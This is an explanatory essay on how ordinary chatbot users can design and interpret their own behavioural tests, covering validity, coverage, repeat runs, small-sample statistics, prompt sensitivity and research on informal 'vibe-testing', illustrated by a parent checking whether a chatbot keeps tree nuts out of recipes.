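# Can non-expert users write valid behavioral tests for the AI systems they rely on?

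## What a user-written test is and when it is valid

A behavioral test checks an AI system's outputs on chosen inputs against a stated expectation. AI companies and university researchers write many such tests. The standardized ones, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method that anyone can use to compare systems. Chatbot users can also write their own tests by typing in requests that matter to them and checking the replies. Such a test takes little time or money and can cover situations that no benchmark does, but it is harder to determine what conclusions its results support.

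Suppose a parent relies on a chatbot for recipes and wants to know whether it keeps out tree nuts, which their child is allergic to. They ask it for ten nut-free dessert recipes, find no nuts in the ingredients, and decide that from now on they can cook from its recipes without checking.

### Items, scoring rule and claim

The ten requests are the test's items. An item is one distinct situation or question. Asking for brownies a second time, or for "brownies a nut-allergic child can eat", tells the parent more about brownies but doesn't add an item. The scoring rule determines whether an output passes. Here it is the parent's own reading of the ingredients, but it could also be a fixed check, such as a search for the word "nut", or a second language model's judgment. The claim is the conclusion the parent wants the results to support, which is that the family can cook from this chatbot without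 checking.

Researchers break down their own tests in much the same way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon and are used to make a claim about it. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The parent's phenomenon is something like care with allergies, but they have not yet had to define it. They would need to decide whether it includes warning about traces of nut in a shop-bought pastry case, and whether it includes remembering the allergy next week. Those decisions determine which items belong in the test and which replies should pass.

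Validity also depends heavily on the scoring rule. Allergy UK's *Tree Nut Allergy* (2026), a factsheet for patients, lists nutmeg, coconut and butternut squash among the foods that people with this allergy do not usually need to avoid. A rule that searches for "nut" would fail all three but pass marzipan and amaretto biscuits, which contain almonds.

### Validity belongs to the conclusion

In educational and psychological testing, the dominant view is that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation or use of test scores, rather than to the test itself. Many textbooks call a test valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which makes validity sound like a property of the test, and some theorists still defend that view. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that the validity of an interpretation or use depends on how well the evidence supports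 the claims being made. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies the same idea to AI, arguing that a conclusion can be as broad as the path from observation to use, "and no broader".

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test's results. The ten desserts give fair support to the conclusion that this chatbot can write a dessert recipe without obvious nuts when told to. The same items and replies give very little support to the conclusion that the parent can stop checking. Kane adds that anyone who evaluates a use of test results must weigh its consequences. Here, a wrong pass could put a child in hospital, which is far worse than losing a recipe to a wrong fail.

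A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is said to measure. The parent wrote "nut-free" in every request, so the test may have measured only whether the chatbot follows an instruction in the current message, and not whether it accounts for the allergy when the message doesn't mention it. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, studied assistants that store facts about a user and look up the relevant ones for each new request. They planted a personal fact in a long simulated chat history, added 38 more sessions, and then tested each assistant with a direct question about the fact and with a request whose right answer depended on it. In their leading example, an assistant correctly recalls a tree-nut allergy but then answers a request for a macaron recipe with one that uses almond flour. Across 125 such tasks, six memory systems answered the direct question correctly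 up to 100% of the time, but none handled more than 14.4% of the indirect requests. The underlying language model handled 84.0% when given the fact directly, so it usually knew enough to connect the fact to the request. The lookup step failed to retrieve the allergy because "tree nuts" and "macaron" share no wording or topic.

Li and colleagues deliberately kept tasks in which the fact and the request look unrelated, and they ran research systems on top of a single model, so the 14.4% does not estimate how often a household chatbot makes such mistakes. But the result undercuts a natural test. A parent who asks "What is my child allergic to?" and gets the right answer has tested whether the chatbot can recall the allergy, but has learned little about whether it will account for the allergy when suggesting a recipe.

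Coverage, a more familiar worry, is whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the quality or "only an easily measurable subset" (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). The parent tested only desserts, the subset that came to mind. Allergy UK also lists pesto, veggie burgers, speciality breads, muesli and gluten-free foods, which often contain almond meal, and notes that tree nuts are common in Indian, Thai and Chinese cooking. Correct answers about ten cakes are therefore no evidence that the system will be right about a curry.

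Situations differ in how the allergy comes up as well as in the dish. In the benchmark *CURATe* (2024), the user mentions a severe allergy or another critical fact in the first message, alongside three unimportant facts, and asks for a related recommendation only in the fifth turn. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) places facts such as a drug allergy in 30-round conversations about reminders and shopping lists, has software compress the conversation to save memory, and then asks about the fact. None of the methods tested kept the allergy when the software had to compress the conversation before receiving the question. These conversations were artificial, designed for diagnosis rather than realism. Still, a parent who opens a new chat for each of ten requests will never encounter the problem.

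A valid test must also agree with an outside standard. A parent who does not know that marzipan is almond paste will pass a cake covered in it, and one who has never made pesto may not think to ask what is in the jar. Comparing the parent's marks with a dietitian's marks on the same replies, or with a published list, can reveal such mistakes. Lists can disagree, though. University of Rochester Medical Center's *Tree Nut Allergy Diet* lists both pesto and pine nuts as foods to avoid, while Allergy UK says that most people with a nut allergy do not need to avoid pine nuts (and warns that pesto may contain other tree nuts too). A pesto recipe whose only nuts are pine nuts therefore fails by the American list but passes, for most patients, by the British guidance. The advice of the child's own allergy clinic takes priority, and the parent should write it into the scoring rule before reading any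 replies.

The last of these properties is reliability, which the California State Personnel Board's manual on hiring tests explains as the consistency of measurements when the testing procedure is repeated. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe recipe one day and one with ground almonds the next. The parent who ran each request once may have been lucky. *Comparison of the Accuracy, Completeness, Reproducibility, and Consistency of Different AI Chatbots*, from December 2024, describes asking several chatbots the same diet questions on three days. In one case, only one chatbot met all four of the paper's measures of nutritional adequacy, and only on the first day. Newer systems have long since replaced those chatbots, but someone who had tested that one only on the first day would have overrated it. Repeating a test guards only against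 luck, so a parent who doesn't know that marzipan contains almonds will pass a recipe that uses it every time.

### Four claims a test can support

Kane's third point is that more ambitious claims require more support. People who test a chatbot tend to draw one of four kinds of conclusion, and the same ten recipes can provide ample support for one kind and almost none for another.

An existence claim holds that a system can behave in a certain way, for example that a chatbot can put nuts in a recipe it calls nut-free. One reproducible case establishes the claim, so coverage hardly matters. Niszczota and Rybicka (2023), in *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, had an early ChatGPT write 56 diets for imaginary people with food allergies and found it generally accurate but able to produce harmful diets. According to a later review, *Large language models in clinical nutrition*,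 the errors included almond milk in a nut-free diet. That error is enough to establish an existence claim about that version of ChatGPT, and it would be enough if a parent had found it. The finder needs to be right about that one reply, save the exact request and reply, and get the fault to appear again. The claim does not extend to later versions, and ten recipes without nuts would not establish that the chatbot never adds them.

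"It never adds nuts" is a rate claim, meaning a claim about how often a system behaves in a certain way, with the rate set at zero. Testing a rate claim requires everything in the previous section. The items have to resemble the family's real requests, so it is better to draw them from old chats and meal plans than to invent them. The scoring rule has to be right about passes as well as failures, because a missed nut lowers the measured failure rate. There also have to be enough items, since a system can pass all of ten items and still have a failure rate that no parent would accept.

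Suppose the parent then tries a second chatbot and wants to claim that it is safer than the first. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that giving both systems the same requests and scoring them the same way is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, if one chatbot has stored the child's allergy from earlier chats and the other runs on a new account, identical recipe requests put them in different situations. If the scoring rule is a search for the word "almond", a chatbot that adds "do not swap in almond milk" fails, while one that suggests marzipan, which is made from almonds, passes.

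A personal-fit claim holds that a system suits one user's tasks and preferences. For example, the recipes use ingredients the local shop sells, the steps are clear, and the children eat the result. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) found that people who informally compare models adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers to suit themselves. They then imitated this with software on coding problems. For a simulated beginner, one model's share of wins over its rival rose from 3% on the original problems to 77% after the software rewrote them for that user. Language models played the users and judged the answers, so the figures don't measure real beginners' preferences, but they do suggest that a general ranking can be a poor guide to personal fit. The user's own judgment is a large part of the standard for personal fit, and no expert can overrule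 a parent on what the children will eat. That authority doesn't extend to the allergy, because whether a dish contains almonds is not a matter of preference, even when the parent includes it in the verdict that the chatbot "works for us".

### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert here is a person without training in AI or in measurement. Non-experts in this sense have very different strengths. A lay user also lacks training in the subject of the test. The parent presumably has no training in dietetics, but may have learned a good deal from years of reading labels. A domain expert, such as a dietitian who tries the same chatbot, would quickly spot the marzipan but might not know that the chatbot could answer differently tomorrow. A technical hobbyist, who has learned to use AI tools by tinkering, can write a script that sends two hundred requests overnight, five times each, but may score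 all thousand replies by searching for "nut", which would miss marzipan.

People who want to widen testing say that AI developers most often lack domain knowledge. *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), gives the example of domestic violence support networks in Mexico, which need to know whether a system can sustain trauma-informed counseling in Spanish. CIP builds a platform for community-written tests, so it has an interest in the argument, but the example is fair because few benchmark authors could say what a good reply looks like in that setting.

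The distinction also affects which people a finding about "users" applies to. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers about how they test models. Of these, 47% were AI experts, 47% were other technical practitioners, and 6%, or about three people, were non-technical.

### The standard that professionals meet

A parent's test should be compared with current professional practice, because it would be unfair to hold a parent to a standard that published tests do not meet. Bean and colleagues give the fullest account of that practice. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, up to 2024, and had 29 expert reviewers code the 445 articles that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so roughly two benchmarks in five had a widely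 agreed definition. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Convenience sampling, the method behind the ten desserts, was the only source of items in 12.3% and one of the sources in another 27.0%.

These figures describe what authors wrote down, which may differ from how good their benchmarks are. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them read, and the review leaves out tests that companies publish outside conferences. But other work describes a similar problem. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that researchers and practitioners appear to move from a broad concept to a measuring instrument with little or no work on defining the concept. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025),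 an interdisciplinary review, reports the same complaint from several critics.

More recently, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank the models in a similar order. But the rankings from safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often agreed only weakly. That could mean that some of the benchmarks are invalid, or that they reflect different and equally defensible ideas of, say, bias. The second explanation is less convincing for BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, because its accuracy score correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. This score is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

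A careful parent can match or beat professional practice in some respects. They can write down what "keeps nuts out" means and test the AI on the week's real dinner requests, whereas fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. They will find it much harder to match professionals on the number of items and repeated runs, or to get a dietitian to check the marks. Weaknesses in professional tests also do not make the parent's claim better supported. If all ten items were desserts, the parent still does not know whether the AI keeps nuts out of a curry.

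## What a small test can show

Suppose the parent fixes the test by drawing ten requests at random from the family's old chats, including some for curries, and asking a dietitian to check the marks. The chatbot passes all ten, and the dietitian agrees with every mark. The coverage and scoring rule are now about as good as a household can make them, but the conclusion still rests on only ten items. We can calculate how much that limits it with simple arithmetic.

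### Ten passes out of ten

If a chatbot fails a share p of requests like these, and the results are independent, it passes all n items with probability (1 − p)^n. A chatbot that puts nuts in one recipe in twenty passes all ten items 60% of the time, and one that puts nuts in one recipe in five still passes all ten 11% of the time.

When a system passes every item on a test, statisticians summarize the result with a 95% upper bound, the failure rate at which the system would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. For n items and a failure rate of p, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 26% for ten items.

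| Items, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a system failing 1 item in 20 passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | almost none |

Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same bounds. At one dinner a night, 299 items would take the parent about ten months.

Ten passes cannot rule out a 26% failure rate, but that does not make such a rate likely. The parent may have good reason to think the true rate is far lower, and a Bayesian analysis can take that into account by starting from a prior belief and updating it on the results. If the parent initially considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, ten passes would bring the expected rate down to 1 in 12 and the upper bound to 24%. A more optimistic prior belief would give lower figures, but much of the parent's confidence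 would then come from that belief rather than from the ten recipes.

### Eight out of ten, or seven against three

The parent also marks whether the steps are clear enough to follow, and eight of the ten recipes pass. The textbook 95% interval for a score is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / n). Here it runs from 55% to 105%, but a score can't exceed 100%. After a perfect score, the same formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that ten passes prove the chatbot never fails.

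The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. The Wilson interval (1927) works better for a sample as small as ten. It includes every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, computing each standard error from that rate instead of from the observed score. For eight passes in ten, it runs from about 49% to 94%, so the steps could be clear anywhere from about half the time to nearly always.

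Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the textbook 95% interval contains the true pass rate on small tests. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. At 100 items, the textbook interval contained it 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation under the same assumptions gives about 87% at 30 items, 77% at ten and 50% at three. Much of the shortfall comes from tests where the answers are all right or all wrong, because the interval then has zero width. This happens in two of every eleven ten-item tests. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, even on the smallest tests.

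Professionals have the same problem. When Bowyer and colleagues recomputed the intervals for a published tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some of the textbook confidence intervals extended past 100% or had zero width.

Failures are more informative than passes here. If one of the ten recipes contains nuts, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 2% to 40%. If three do, it is 11% to 60%. A parent of an allergic child wouldn't accept even the low end of either range, so ten items can be enough to reject a chatbot for this job, but not to approve one.

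To compare two chatbots, the parent reads their recipes for the same ten requests and prefers chatbot A's in seven. If the two were equally good, each preference would be a coin toss. The sign test gives the probability that ten tosses split at least this unevenly in either direction. For 7 to 3 that probability (the p-value) is 0.34, for 8 to 2 it is 0.11, and for 9 to 1 it is 0.02. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05, so only nine or ten preferences for the same chatbot would count as good evidence of a difference. A test this small will also miss real differences. If the parent would prefer chatbot A 80% of the time in the long run, only 38% of ten-request tests would split 9 to 1 or better in its favor.

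*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes a comparison of about this size. Claude Opus 5 solved 28 of the solvable problems and the older Opus 4.8 solved 24. This is weak evidence that Opus 5 is better, because only the eight problems that just one of the models solved can distinguish them. Opus 5 solved six of those and Opus 4.8 solved two, which gives an exact p-value of 0.29.

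### New items or more repeats

A parent with a free evening could write more requests, reword the ten they have, or send the same ten again. To see which helps most, think of the mark on one reply as the chatbot's overall average plus three deviations. One comes from the item, because some dishes are harder than others. One comes from the wording, and one from the run, because the chatbot chooses its words partly at random. With I items, J wordings of each item and K runs of each wording, the average mark contains I separate item deviations, I × J wording deviations and I × J × K run deviations. Averaging independent deviations divides their variance by their number, so:

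variance of the score = item variance / I + wording variance / (I × J) + run variance / (I × J × K)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true average.

Suppose the variances between items, wordings and runs are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.06. Their sum is 0.20, the variance of a pass-or-fail mark for a system that passes about 72% of the time. Ten items run once give a standard error of 0.14. Running three wordings of each item three times takes 90 replies and lowers the standard error to 0.11. Running thirty different items once takes only 30 replies and lowers it to 0.08. Even unlimited rewordings and reruns of the original ten items would leave a standard error of 0.10, because they don't reduce the variance between items.

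Adding a new item reduces every term in the formula because it brings a new situation, a new wording and a new run, while repeating an item reduces only the run variance. So by the formula, it is best to spread a fixed number of replies over as many items as possible. Repeats make more sense when good items are scarce, or when the system is so erratic that the run variance dominates.

Systems differ a good deal in how much their answers vary between runs. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark built on satellite images, includes results for 226 questions that 12 models each answered three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193 questions, wrong every time on 20 and inconsistent on 13. Those counts imply a run variance of about 0.02 and an item variance of about 0.08, which includes any effect of wording because each question had only one wording. On a ten-question test, running each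 question three times instead of once would lower the standard error only from 0.100 to 0.093, while running thirty questions once each would lower it to 0.058. GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent on 100 questions, and its run variance of about 0.15 exceeds its item variance of about 0.09. For that model, three runs would help much more, lowering the standard error from 0.16 to 0.12, but thirty questions run once would still lower it further, to 0.09.

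All this assumes that the items are drawn independently from the situations the claim covers, and the ten desserts were not. Twenty more cakes would have narrowed the parent's interval without testing a wider range of situations. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests whose questions come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, and found that intervals that ignore the clusters contain the true rate less often than they should.

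Repeating the same items shows whether a fault happens every time or only sometimes, which adding new items can't. In the engineering study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had overlapping intervals on their first runs through 25 problems. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, shows a similar pattern over 161 tasks run three times. The models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent.

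Run variance is also hard to eliminate. Programmers can set a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that models accessed through cloud services still varied somewhat from run to run at that setting. Users of ordinary chat windows usually cannot change the temperature.

A consistent answer can still be wrong. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time, yet it contradicted itself on about 21% of personality items that state opposite things. Asking the opposite question exposed these contradictions, which repeating the same question could not have done.

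### Rewording the request

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a system's results when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. Language models are reputed to be highly prompt-sensitive. If they are, the wording term in the formula is large, and the results of a test with one phrasing per item depend heavily on the phrasings chosen.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. They scored the answers in two ways. The older, rigid methods compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options, or matched the text of its answer against a key. The other method used an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer means the same as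 the correct one (though wording affects such judges too). On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one model's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the LLM judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

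A well-designed fixed check can be as stable as a judge. On a mathematics benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a check that recognizes equivalent expressions, and its results varied as little as the judge's. A search for the word "nut" is more rigid, and a reworded request can change its result just by leading the chatbot to add "contains no nuts".

So average scores are steadier than their reputation suggests, but individual answers are less steady. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time, ranging from 88% on short factual questions to 52% on graduate-level science. They interpret this as minimal variation, which is fair for an average because changes in opposite directions cancel out. But a parent about to cook a particular dish depends on a single answer, and for more than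 a quarter of the questions at least one phrasing changed the verdict. Some of those changes may be marking errors, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found the same contrast in a different kind of model. The study presented 731 ten-option questions to the Jev models in eight ways. Average accuracy changed by about two points, but the models lost 28% to 29.5% of the answers they had initially got right.

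Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from changes other than rewording. *Measured or Real?* (2026) separated the effects of wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The accuracy of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, varied by 52 points across 32 set-ups. The main cause was a fixed pair of worked examples, which few people would include in an everyday request to a chatbot. Adding them cut the model's accuracy from 88.5% to 67.7%.

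Differences in score that seem to come from a prompt's wording can also come from the choice of questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, compared 20 prompts on three small open models, ranking them on five random draws of 50, 100 or 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. The weak prompts consistently ranked low, but the top prompt changed between draws. Even with 200 questions, the most frequent winner came first in only one to three of the five draws. The prompts stayed the same, so the changes in ranking came from which questions were drawn. Someone who tries 20 phrasings on ten recipes and adopts the best scorer has probably picked a decent phrasing, but has little reason to believe that it is better than the runner-up.

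The evidence closest to the parent's worry is also the weakest. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded medical exam questions for five models and concluded that even minor changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% when the rewording changed the sentence structure. These figures measure how often responses were valid, not how often they were correct, and they come from samples of 100 questions and models as old as GPT-3.5. In one of the paper's examples, a model given a reworded prompt puts the correct diagnosis under the wrong labels and loses marks for following the format badly. Hua and colleagues' point about rigid scoring applies directly here.

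It is better for the parent to phrase each new item the way someone in the family would really type it, including hurried and misspelled requests. The wording then varies along with the dish without extra work, so the parent does not need to send every request in twelve versions.

### Right once and right every time

Repeats and rewordings matter more when the claim is that a system gets something right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies that standard in a benchmark of 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four closely related prompts. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct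 answers in all.

The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% on the stricter standard. All five could solve every family, since each reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

If errors occurred at random at a rate of 3%, only about 61% of families would get through 16 tries without one. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in a minority of families that are hard for the models. This item variance affects what a small test is likely to find. Someone who drew ten of these prompts at random and ran each one once would see a perfect score about three times in four, even though the model fails at least once in roughly one family in seven.

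The 86% is not an estimate of how chatbots do on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had made an error on it. This makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of easy questions. Misread images also account for 73% of the wrong answers, a problem that a typed recipe request avoids. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts with images and 228 with text alone. People also get some of these questions wrong, and Faisal gives the human raters' accuracy on a single attempt as 90.8%. But a parent who plans to stop checking is relying on the chatbot to be right every time, which is a harder standard than being right on one try per request.

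### What ten items can support

A small test can support an existence claim better than the other three kinds of claim, because an existence claim needs only one reproducible case. Ten items have a 65% chance of revealing a fault that affects one request in ten, but only about a 10% chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred, so they are a reasonable way to search for common faults but a poor way to search for rare ones.

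A small test can support only a rough claim about how often a chatbot fails. Ten passes support "it does not fail most of the time", which is worth knowing about a new chatbot but falls far short of showing the parent that it is safe to stop checking. A small test is much better at showing that the failure rate is too high, and for an allergy, two or three failures in ten are enough to conclude that.

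To claim that one chatbot is better than another, the parent needs a nearly one-sided result. Nine preferences out of ten are enough if the parent planned a single comparison and did not try several pairs of chatbots until one pair split 9 to 1. Seven out of ten could occur even if the two chatbots were equally good. The parent can still choose the chatbot that won, because they have to use one of them and picking the slightly worse one does little harm.

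The personal-fit claim may be less uncertain than calculated so far, because it may cover few situations. The formula treats the ten items as a sample from an endless supply. If the family rotates through only twelve dishes, ten items cover most of them, and the item term shrinks to a sixth of its size (the general factor is 1 minus the share of situations tested). The remaining variance comes mostly from wording and runs, so it becomes worthwhile to run the same requests a second and third time. The same reasoning would tighten the bound on nuts for those twelve dishes, but not for any new recipe that someone in the family asks for.

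## How people test AI systems without help

Most people trying out a chatbot would not plan enough to draw items at random from old chats and ask a dietitian to check the marks. It is easier to type in something you need, read the answer and form an opinion. Researchers have studied this kind of testing through surveys, online reviews, diaries, donated chat logs and sessions in which people think aloud while they work. Many of the people they studied were students or technical users, who may test more carefully than most people do without help.

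### Vibe-testing

Vibe-testing means evaluating a model informally by trying your own prompts and judging the answers by your own criteria. Of the 51 volunteers whom Itzhak and colleagues surveyed, 82% said they had done it and 14% were not sure. The 82% is not an estimate for chatbot users in general, because the researchers recruited through social media posts aimed at a technical audience, and a survey about vibe-testing probably appeals most to people who already enjoy it. The survey may not include any lay users, since even the 6% whom the paper describes as non-technical called themselves "somewhat technical" on the questionnaire.

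About 74% of the survey's respondents tested models on tasks from their own work, 65% compared the outputs of different models, 49% checked tone or personality, and 45% gave deliberately vague instructions to see how the model handled them. Only 39% ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer changed. About half improvised their prompts for each new model, while 10% had a consistent set. When asked which aspects of a response matter most, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity, 41% fit with their workflow and 20% consistency.

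Tasks from your own work make good test items, but improvising new ones each time makes it hard to compare models. Someone who tries this month's model on this month's problems and finds it better than the previous model can't tell whether the model improved or the problems got easier.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. With help from language models, they sorted what the reviewers did into two lists. Seven "input dimensions" describe the requests:

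- the type of task
- its difficulty
- whether it comes from a real situation
- the role or audience the user specifies
- how much the request leaves unsaid
- how strict its constraints are
- whether it comes with material to work from, such as a document

Eleven "output dimensions" describe how reviewers judged the answers. Three are correctness, consistency and trustworthiness, but most concern the experience of using the model: clarity, mental effort, tone, fit with the user's workflow, how strongly the model resists instructions, how it handles ambiguity and how human it seems. The eleventh is how the reviewer set up the comparison. Neither list covers how many situations a reviewer tried or whether those were typical, and a rate claim depends on both. The researchers chose the 40 reports for variety, so the lists show what reviewers sometimes do but not how often they do it.

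To find out whether these choices affect the result, the researchers automated them. They wrote short descriptions of four programmers, including a beginner who wants clear, well-explained code. A language model rewrote 100 problems from a coding benchmark as each programmer might ask them. Two competing models answered each problem, and a panel of language models judged which answer suited that programmer better. In three of the four match-ups, the panel included one or both of the competitors. An answer that passed the benchmark's tests automatically beat one that failed them. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything personal.

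The table shows how often the first model in each pair won for the simulated beginner.

| Models compared | Original problems | Neutral rewording | Personalized requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Gemma 3 4B | 48% | 44% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-14B | 54% | 54% | 54% |

The judges applied the beginner's criteria in all three columns, so the reversals come from the rewritten requests. Itzhak and colleagues looked at some of the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tends to give short solutions by default, while GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor. A beginner who pastes in a bare problem would therefore prefer GPT-OSS-20B. The personalized requests asked for explanations, and GPT-5.1 then gave them. For the simulated advanced developer, who wants brief answers, GPT-5.1 beat both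 rivals before and after personalization.

Models may favor their own answers when judging, so the researchers also recounted the results without votes from judges that were also competitors. The beginner's reversals remained, with GPT-5.1 winning 72% of the personalized problems against GPT-OSS-20B and 93% against GPT-4o. For the advanced developer, however, the recount lowered GPT-5.1's share of the personalized problems against GPT-OSS-20B from 58% to 40%, turning a win into a loss.

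Most of these wins had little to do with correctness. When the researchers counted a problem as a tie if both answers passed the benchmark's tests, 84% of the personalized problems in the comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o became ties, and GPT-5.1 won only 15%. The 94% in the table mostly reflects preferences between two working answers, so it measures personal fit and is weak evidence of which model writes better code.

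It is also unclear whether real beginners would share the preference. Six graduate students, playing the part of the simulated users, judged a sample of the same comparisons. They agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original problems but only 50% of the time on the personalized ones, where they agreed with one another 40% of the time. The students found the longer answers exhausting to compare, and the sample was tiny, so Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the check inconclusive. But the reversals came from the personalized requests, so the experiment shows only that a personal test can rank models differently from a benchmark, not that users' own tests are right.

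### Generalizing from a single case

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) examined how people test a chatbot while trying to improve it. Ten people who were not AI experts tried to improve a GPT-3 chatbot that talks an amateur cook through a recipe. They changed its behavior by writing instructions in plain English.

Participants tested the bot opportunistically. They typically chatted with it until it did something wrong, changed the instructions, and checked whether that one problem had gone away. If it had, they moved on without checking whether the new instruction worked in other conversations or had broken something else, although the researchers' software supported more systematic testing. They also overgeneralized from failures, sometimes abandoning an instruction because it had failed once.

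Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to people's experience of instructing other people. If you tell a kitchen helper to leave out the nuts and they do so once, you can reasonably assume they understood. A single success from a chatbot is much weaker evidence, because it may depend on the wording, the dish or luck. After one pass, the formula for a perfect score gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, so the chatbot could still fail most of the time.

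As evidence about prompting, the study is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 was far harder to steer than current chatbots and many of the participants' struggles would not arise today. The habit of checking a fix only once depends less on the model. Few people in the survey by Itzhak and colleagues re-run prompts, which suggests that the habit persists even among technical users. Better models may also make it harder to notice. A few more conversations will probably expose an instruction that works only half the time, but if it works 19 times out of 20, the user can go on for weeks believing that they have fixed the problem.

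### Testing cases that fit the guess

People also tend to test a belief on cases where they expect it to hold. *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, by the psychologist Peter Wason (1960), describes a classic demonstration. Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each set, he told them whether it followed the rule. A student who guessed "even numbers going up by two" would propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. The actual rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Only six of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule.

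Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have refuted the guess, because the student would have expected a "no" and heard a "yes". Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call trying a case that fits your guess a positive test. They show that whether a positive test can reveal a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the truth. They argue that it is too simple to treat the puzzle, as many people do, as proof that we look for confirmation when we should try to prove ourselves wrong.

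In Wason's puzzle, the guess is too narrow. Every set of even numbers going up by two is also in increasing order, so no positive test can get a "no". A parent can make the same mistake. Suppose that after one bad recipe they start every request with "You are an allergy dietitian", get nine good recipes, and conclude that the phrase keeps nuts out. The chatbot might have handled those nine requests correctly anyway, but no request that includes the phrase can reveal this. To find out, the parent has to try requests without the phrase, throwing away any recipe that contains nuts.

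Only positive tests can refute a guess that is too broad, such as "We can cook anything it suggests." That guess covers every recipe, so every request is a positive test, and a single recipe with almonds refutes it. The ten desserts were a weak test because they covered too narrow a range, not because the parent expected them to pass.

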